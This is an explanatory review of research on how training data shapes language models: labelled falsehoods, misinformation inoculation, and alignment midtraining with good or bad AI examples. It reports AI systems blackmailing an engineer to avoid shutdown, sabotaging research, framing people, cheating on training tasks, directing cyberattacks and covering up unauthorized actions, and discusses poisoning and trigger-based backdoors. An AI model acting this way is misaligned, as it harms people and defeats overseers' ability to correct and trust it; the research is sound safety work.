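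Anyone who writes a correction has to decide whether to repeat the false claim. Fact-checkers usually do, because their readers need to know which claim they mean. A person who reads a page headed "everything below is false" is unlikely to believe its claims, and a model given the page in its prompt doesn't treat them as true either. But training a model on the same page can teach it the claims as if they were true.

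Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on 40,000 machine-written documents that supported a false claim. In some versions, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and was meant to make models believe something false. In others, a longer notice also listed which parts were untrue. Both notices weakened the models' acceptance of outrageous claims but made little or no difference for plausible ones, such as a false result for a 2022 vote on abortion in Kansas. When asked, the models easily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy.

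Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, found much the same in an 8-billion-parameter model. Some training documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and others described people and things that don't exist. One version had no labels, and another had strongly worded statements before and after each text saying that none of it was true. The table shows how often the trained models treated the claims as false.

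| False claims | No labels | Labels before and after | No labels, with Penman's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran's gold medal | 22% | 22% | 94% |
| An invented dentist | 30% | 0% | 76% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% | 89% |
| 50 other invented subjects | 7% | 12% | 94% |

Penman's method changes how the model learns from a text without changing the text itself. A small helper network alters each adjustment to the model's parameters so that the model learns the document's contents as fiction. Penman first trained this network to imitate a model that had been told in its prompt which claims were fictional. The network then worked on documents it had never processed before. But developers must already know which documents are false to decide which ones to run through it, and Penman has tested it only on a small set of added parameters in one model.

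It is still uncertain why labels fail. Penman suggests that the label's length relative to the document may matter. If a 1,000-token page about Dorvane has a 60-token label, 94% of the tokens the model learns to predict belong to the false account. Another possible reason is that nothing else in the training data shows what the label means for the claim. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, models did learn to distrust a source marked only by a random string, but other text in the data kept contradicting that source. If the missing context is the reason, labelled falsehoods would do less harm in a corpus that also contained plain statements of the truth, but neither study of labels tested this.

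Slocum and colleagues found one kind of notice that worked. They trained a model on conversations in which an instruction listed the false claims and told the model to pretend they were true. The model stopped repeating the claims once the researchers removed the instruction. They think the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction was less effective at the top of a document, and simply stating in a conversation that the claims were false had no effect on plausible ones.

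### Training a model to reject false claims

Other researchers have used falsehoods in training data differently and with more success. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) propose what they call model immunization. They pair each claim that fact-checkers have debunked with a correction, present the claim as something a user might say, and fine-tune the model to respond with the correction.

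They tested this with 1,611 false claims and their corrections, which made up 5% of the data. The rest was ordinary questions and true answers. After training, four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters rejected an average of 76.0% of 200 false claims that weren't in the training data, up from 45.8%. Their average score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 40.1% to 52.5%.

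The effect carried over to other subjects, though less strongly. A model trained only on health claims rejected 84.2% of new false health claims, 68.5% of false science claims and 61.8% of false political claims. A larger share brought little further benefit. In one model, raising it from 5% to 20% increased the rejection rate from 79.0% to 85.0%, but lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 57.9% to 55.2%.

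It's unclear what caused the improvement. Raza and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on the corrections alone, so the false claims may have added nothing. They also didn't report how often the models rejected true claims. A model that disputed everything would get a perfect score for rejecting false claims, and the researchers list excessive refusal as a risk.

Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a better comparison in *Beyond Belief*. They fine-tuned two models on 249 false notices, such as fake demands for payment, each paired with a refusal, and 249 genuine notices, each paired with the requested action. Comparison models received the same amount of training on genuine notices only. The false notices made the models less likely to carry out harmful requests from real scams and debunked claims that weren't in the training data. But the models also became less useful for genuine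 requests, one more than the other.

The protection was strongest when the researchers first asked the model to rate how credible the notice was. Without that step it was weaker, and in one model it varied a lot from run to run. As in the capital game, judging correctly in reply to a direct question didn't ensure that a model behaved correctly. Before any such training, five models carried out between 27% and 99% of the false requests they had just rated untrustworthy.

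Kanaan and colleagues also tried putting warnings in the prompt. A simple warning reduced harmful actions in four of the five models, and adding examples of misinformation with rebuttals worked no better. The simple warning cut harmful actions by Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash from 29% to 7%, but it also cut the share of genuine requests the model completed from 89% to 48%.

The labelled documents give the model practice in writing the false account at length, whereas the successful training examples, which pair a debunked claim with its correction, give it practice in writing the correction. An ordinary fact-checking article falls somewhere in between, because it repeats the claim once or twice and devotes the rest to the facts. None of these experiments tested such articles, so advice on how to write them has to be inferred.

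Someone writing a page about Dorvane should probably include the full statement "Dorvane damages the liver when taken with alcohol" and repeat it several times in different words. "It is a myth that Dorvane is safe with alcohol" is also true, but most of the sentence is the false claim. If readers need to see the myth, the writer can quote it briefly and deny it in the same sentence. A banner at the top of the page that says "false" is less reliable because text extraction may remove it and leave the claim. The bushfire results suggest that the writer should also choose carefully the words that connect the facts. A page that corrected the number of people with liver damage but still described their drinking as "unrelated" would repeat the part of the story most likely to last.

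## Improving a model's conduct by adding good examples

Although a page about Dorvane can directly contradict a false claim, no single statement can correct a model's tendency to deceive. Improving a model's general conduct therefore depends on good examples carrying over to situations nobody wrote about, and on the effect surviving the rest of training. This is the last premise of the argument for optimism, and since the start of 2026 several groups have tested it by training models on large amounts of text about well-behaved AI.

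### How text about AI could shape an AI

A modern model's training data contains a lot about AI, including films in which a computer turns on its crew and research papers on models that deceive their testers. If most of the AI systems in that data lie to avoid being shut down, a model in the role of an AI assistant may do the same, because it predicts that this is how an AI behaves. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means conduct the developer did not intend. Examples of AI systems behaving well could improve a model's conduct through the same mechanism, which is the argument for the positive AI characters that Marks and colleagues recommend.

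*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the mechanism. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional scenario in which an AI agent could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and relied on what it had learned in pretraining about AI in such stories. Safety training had improved the character called Claude more than AI characters in general.

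### Good examples from the start of training

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI. Each model received 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining. One model got ordinary data, and another got data with most text about AI filtered out. Two more got all the ordinary data plus machine-written news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, film plots and similar documents, which made up about 1% of the total, or 5.5 billion tokens. For one of these models, the added documents showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, and for the other they showed AI systems behaving badly.

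The researchers then gave the models questions with two possible answers. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it either follow the developers' specification or be secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The misaligned answer always offered something useful for almost any goal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown.

The model trained on ordinary data picked the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding good examples cut this to 9%, filtering cut it to 31%, and adding bad examples raised it to 51%. The researchers also trained versions that received the extra documents only late, either during midtraining or in a further billion tokens after it. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column is for models that had been post-trained and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

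| Training data | Before post-training, questions the documents covered | Before post-training, other questions | After post-training, questions the documents covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Good examples in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 14% |
| Good examples after midtraining only | 1% | 1% | 9% |
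| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Bad examples after midtraining only | 74% | 68% | 43% |

Every model had the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The advantage from good examples remained afterward. Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the gap was a little smaller, at 13% against 35%, and the model with good examples got slightly worse during post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute the decline to the safety examples in post-training, which dealt mostly with toxic text and dangerous requests and included little about deception or seeking power.

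Adding the documents late gave most of the benefit. The versions that received them only in midtraining or afterwards used about 500 million tokens of good examples, a tenth of what the other model received during pretraining alone. Misalignment rates also levelled off early in midtraining, so even less text might have been enough. So a developer can try this on an existing model without repeating months of pretraining.

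Across seven tests of general ability, the models trained with good examples averaged between 45% and 47%, compared with 49% for the ordinary model. The model that received good examples throughout training scored 55% on a test of everyday physical reasoning, compared with 66% for the ordinary model, but it followed instructions equally well. The researchers could do only one training run of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

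They also checked whether harmless fine-tuning would undo the gain, because developers and their customers often train a finished model further. After another 728 million tokens of Python problems and multiple-choice questions, all the models chose misaligned actions about as often as before.

### What the two-choice test measures

A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time. The ordinary model chose it 45% of the time, which is so close to chance that it may reflect the lack of a clear preference more than a tendency towards bad conduct. The good examples gave the model a strong preference for the aligned action, at least in this format, which it had practised on a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions during midtraining.

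The documents also matched the test closely. The researchers took 2,671 test questions based on articles and similar sources, and had other models write an average of 2,815 good documents for each one, or about 7.5 million in total. Each document is about an AI that faces a similar situation, takes the right action and explains why it avoided the other one. A model trained on thousands of good examples for each question should do well on those questions.

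To test whether the model had just memorised answers, Tice and colleagues held back 1,503 questions based on textbooks and generated no documents for them. Good examples still cut misaligned choices on these questions from 40% to 6%, so the model hadn't just memorised answers. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about the same dangers, so the result shows only that the improvement carries over to new questions of a familiar kind. Models this small can't carry out long tasks with real tools well enough to test whether their behaviour would improve there too.

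On personality questionnaires given before post-training, the model trained with good examples scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the ordinary model. Post-training removed most of this difference. Scores on traits such as openness and extraversion hardly changed at any point.

Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 are ordinary models of similar size that the Allen Institute trained without these documents. With the same instruction, Olmo 2 chose the misaligned action 8% of the time and Olmo 3 13% of the time, compared with 9% for Tice and colleagues' model. Both Olmo models had a much larger amount of ordinary training than Tice and colleagues' models. A developer who already trains models thoroughly may therefore have less to gain from good examples than the drop from 34% to 9% suggests, at least on this test.

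### Filtering compared with adding

Adding good text worked much better than removing bad text. The crude filter for bad text matched particular words and phrases, including names such as HAL 9000 and technical terms such as "large language models", and flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. Using it would reduce misaligned choices to 31%, but would also remove a lot of harmless material about computing.

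Tice and colleagues suggest that a filtered model knows too little about the situations in the test. Their good documents often show an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it, while the filtered corpus contained hardly any examples of an AI acting well or badly in a dangerous position. A new employee who has never heard of insider trading is similarly unprepared when a friend asks for a tip.

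Combining filtering with good examples was only slightly better than adding good examples alone. Before post-training, the model made misaligned choices 4% of the time with both methods and 9% with good examples alone. After post-training, the combination was still better when the model was instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless (7% compared with 9%), but worse without that instruction (16% compared with 13%). Filtering may still be worthwhile for specific information, such as how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which a misaligned model could use to avoid detection.

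This is one of the better results for people who hope that good text can outweigh bad. The good documents worked even though they made up only about 1% of the corpus, which still contained all its ordinary stories about dangerous machines. However, most of the flagged text was about technical subjects, and nobody had written it to compete with the good examples.

The results for models trained on bad examples are harder to understand. The model that received them throughout training had a rate of 21% after post-training, better than the ordinary model's 34%. This resembles the result with 4chan text, where some bad data made a model easier to correct later. But models that received bad examples only late in training did worse than the ordinary model, at 42% or 43%. Tice and colleagues describe the harm from bad examples as modest compared with the benefit from good ones. That is true of the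 models trained on them throughout, but not of the late versions before post-training, where bad examples raised the rate from 45% to 74%.

### A larger model and more realistic tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. Between pretraining and post-training, one copy was trained on 340 million tokens of the good examples, another on 340 million tokens of the bad ones, and a third on neither. The researchers then trained all three on example answers and used reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks. They left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

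The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions. The gaps between them were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the questions based on textbooks. All three also chose the aligned action much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models did, so they had less room to improve.

This order did not hold in more realistic tests. OpenAI ran seven tests in a chat format, including one that continued real, anonymized ChatGPT conversations that tended to produce deceptive answers. The models trained on good and bad examples scored about the same on five of them. The model trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being, while the model trained on good examples did better in a scenario that tempted it to blackmail someone. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither set of documents.

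OpenAI also tested the models as agents that carry out tasks with tools. Some tasks offered a chance to break rules secretly. Others were coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The model trained on good examples did best on some of these tests and worst on another, and the averages for the three models did not differ significantly.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
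| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar in size to o4-mini |
| Good examples | 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or about 500 million late | 340 million tokens, between pretraining and post-training |
| Later training | Conversations and preference pairs, some of them about safety | Example answers and reinforcement learning, without safety training |
| Tests | Two-choice questions, personality questionnaires | Two-choice questions, chat, agent tasks |
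| Effect of good examples | Large on two-choice questions | Smaller on two-choice questions, inconsistent elsewhere |

Both studies found an effect on two-choice questions, so their results agree where they overlap. Only OpenAI ran the realistic tests. OpenAI's researchers say that 340 million tokens may have been too few. But Tice and colleagues got a large effect from about 500 million, so the number of tokens can't be the whole explanation unless larger models need more. OpenAI's researchers also suggest adding the documents earlier in training, or using different ones, such as explanations of the rules the model is meant to follow.

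Their most interesting suggestion is that the documents helped by making misalignment a more prominent topic, regardless of how the AI in them behaved. A model that has learned a lot about AI misconduct may more easily learn better conduct during reinforcement learning. This would explain why bad examples sometimes helped as much as good ones. But documents about AI in contrived dilemmas might also teach a model to recognise tests, so that it scores better without behaving any better outside them. Neither study measured this.

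### Fiction written for models

People outside the large companies have tried to supply good examples too. Aaron Silverbook, who runs a project called Hyperstition AI, released 5,000 AI-written novels that retell well-known plots, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a helpful AI companion who never turns evil. The plots came from existing books and plot summaries because models are bad at ending their own stories at the right point.

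Another corpus consists of stories about angelic beings who are always good to people, set in places such as ancient Egypt and Elizabethan England. Each story illustrates three principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Silverbook's team referred to the beings by a symbol instead of a word, so that after training a developer could tell the model that it was one of them. If this worked, the model would draw on the stories and ignore descriptions of AI in the rest of its training data. Silverbook did not really expect success but thought the experiment was cheap enough to be worth running.

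Geodesic Research's *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al.) tested both collections in midtraining, using 881 million tokens of the novels and 346 million tokens of the stories about angelic beings. Both did far worse than the documents based on test questions. The angel stories had a mildly positive result when the prompt told the model that it was one of the beings. A model trained on the stories then chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model. This result is uncertain because the models with stories had also trained on the filtered corpus, and filtering alone had cut misaligned choices from 45% to 31%.

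The two collections together contain about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 5.5 billion in the main experiment, but their size probably wasn't the problem, since about 500 million tokens of the other documents were enough when the researchers added them late. Tice and colleagues think those documents may have worked mainly because they closely matched the test. They also point out that most of a novel is plot and scenery, and that a small model may not be able to generalize from characters being kind to each other on a river raft to being honest about its own successor.

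Silverbook has since become more pessimistic that fiction is an efficient way to give a model a character, and now suspects that short, direct and very repetitive text would work better. Telling a model that it is an angelic being could also confuse it, because it isn't one in everyday use.

The stories reached a model because a research group agreed to train on them. Relying on web crawlers would be much harder. One percent of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix is about 59 billion tokens, or 40 million essays of 1,500 tokens each. The number of good documents may matter more than their share, as it does with backdoors, but nobody has tested this. Even if it does, 500 million tokens would be about 330,000 essays. If each essay had the 17% chance of reaching the training data estimated for a careful author's article, people would have to publish nearly two million. A writer who wants to improve a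 model's conduct would do better to persuade one developer to use a corpus than to wait for crawlers to find it.

### Reasons as well as actions

The strongest results on realistic behaviour come from Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic. They used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can reach its goal only by doing something plainly wrong. In the best-known one, the agent learns from company emails that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer up to 96% of the time.

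The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which an assistant resists a temptation much like those in the test. Misconduct across three dilemmas (blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used transcripts in which the assistant also explained the values behind its decision, the rate fell to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens of these transcripts it fell to about 1%.

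An even better set of conversations gave the dilemma to the *user*, who could achieve something reasonable by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on the 85 million tokens that imitated the test. It also improved the model's conduct in a broader automated audit, which covered many other kinds of situation. The training that imitated the test had not improved those audit results, so a developer who looked only at blackmail would have overestimated the progress.

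The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. As the last step in preparing each conversation, Claude rewrote the response after comparing it with the relevant part of its constitution. Without this step, misconduct was 19%, only slightly lower than with no extra training, so ordinary well-meant text may do very little, even on the right subject.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried documents and stories in the style of pretraining text. In one experiment, documents about Claude's constitution together with stories about admirable AI characters cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. None of the stories was written to resemble the dilemmas, and many showed the character staying calm, taking criticism well or setting a boundary in an ordinary difficult conversation.

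This seems to conflict with the poor results from Silverbook's fiction. The models were different, though, and Anthropic's stories described how the AI character thinks and feels, whereas the novels often gave the AI a minor part. Kutasov and colleagues don't know what makes a story effective. They think the emphasis on good mental health matters but say that any stories about kind and ethical AI might be enough.

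The gains also lasted through reinforcement learning. The researchers prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model and gave each the same reinforcement learning aimed at harmless conduct. The versions that started better stayed ahead. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code, which might be why the effect of its documents faded. But no study has compared the two kinds of reinforcement learning on the same model.

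Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They also found that the models gave different answers depending on whether a question was about what Claude believes or what "you" believe, which suggests that the models had not fully adopted the character in the documents.

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test. That score is weak evidence of good conduct in general for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic trained both on dilemmas similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5, which had the broader training.

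The question remains open for newer models. Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. A model can evidently score perfectly on one set of dilemmas and still do serious harm elsewhere.

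### When later training points the other way

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (September 2026) ran the most demanding independent test so far in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using models of up to 110 billion parameters and up to a billion tokens of midtraining. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter by sharing out the work fairly and ignoring price. Another described clerks who always choose the cheapest crew.

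After 190 million tokens of these documents, the largest model trained on 8,192 example decisions. In every example, the crew that the charter favored was also the cheapest, so the examples didn't show which motive was right. The researchers then tested the model on cases where the charter and the lowest price favored different crews. The model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, while the model trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Both had seen identical examples, so the difference came from the documents, as supporters of the method hope.

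Then the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The model with the charter documents followed the charter only 13% of the time. In the reverse experiment, choices of the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. The replacements totalled fewer than 100,000 tokens. Larger models and models trained on more documents were also sensitive to conflicting examples.

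The other 8,028 examples fitted both motives, so they didn't train the model to favour either. The 164 that did distinguish the motives all favoured the same one. This is similar to a backdoor, where the amount of text without the trigger hardly matters. If that's the right explanation, developers who add documents about good conduct also need to find the few later examples that reward something else. Mixed signals were also harmful, weakening both motives when 10% of the examples favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit.

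Asking the model about its values would not have revealed the problem. The two charter models recited and endorsed the charter about equally often, although only one had seen conflicting examples. Tian and Rizoiu found a similar gap in the capital game.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn a rule from documents when no later example demonstrates it. They left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the example decisions. The largest model followed those two clauses 19% of the time without the charter documents and 53% of the time with them. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the increase was only from 26% to 37%. The gain shrank further when the researchers replaced documents that showed clerks applying the two clauses with general descriptions of the clauses. In a separate test with a made-up programming language, models followed the undemonstrated rules less as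 fine-tuning went on.

The effect also depended on the kind of later training. In a 26-billion-parameter model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning but only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model could reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

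Most of these results come from single runs in one simple, invented setting, and the researchers expect leading companies to have better methods than those published. Kutasov and colleagues' success suggests they do. But other work since the summer is also mixed. Baines and colleagues cite Cho and others, who found that documents about a constitution helped in several settings, though less when a model had to resist active pressure. They also cite O'Brien and others, who found that midtraining can influence what a model learns from later training, but that the result is sensitive to details of the set-up.

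*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes another failure. A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks often starts to misbehave in unrelated ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad character. Hoping to prevent this, the researchers wrote documents saying that this kind of cheating is compatible with being a well-behaved AI. The model accepted the idea and defended it in a debate, but the misbehaviour still spread. Telling the model in its training prompts that the cheating was acceptable worked much better. Tice and colleagues also found that their good examples did not stop narrow bad training from causing general misconduct.

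### Nobody has tried it against an attacker

None of these trials included an opponent trying to make the model behave badly. Tice and colleagues trained some models on good documents and others on bad ones, but never trained one model on both. The ordinary web text in their corpus included many depictions of sinister machines, but the people who wrote it weren't trying to counteract the good documents.

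Baines and colleagues' 164 conflicting examples come closest to a deliberate attack, but the researchers added them directly to the fine-tuning data. An attacker who can only publish on the web has much less chance of getting text into that data and would probably have to rely on pretraining, where Tice and colleagues' bad examples did the least damage. Someone who could get text into a dataset that developers use for midtraining or fine-tuning would be a more serious threat.

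An attacker could also tie the bad conduct to a trigger. Good examples would then probably do little to reduce it, and they might strengthen the backdoor, as similar clean examples did in Clarke and colleagues' small fine-tuning runs. Nobody knows whether a billion tokens about honest assistants would also strengthen a backdoor planted during pretraining.

Testing whether good documents can outweigh bad ones would be fairly cheap. Tice and colleagues put the cost of training one of their models from scratch at about $35,000, and adding documents late in training costs far less. A group could train copies of the same model on good and bad documents in several proportions, have one team write the bad documents after reading the good ones, and make some of the bad conduct appear only in response to a trigger. It could then test the models on tasks that resemble neither set of documents.
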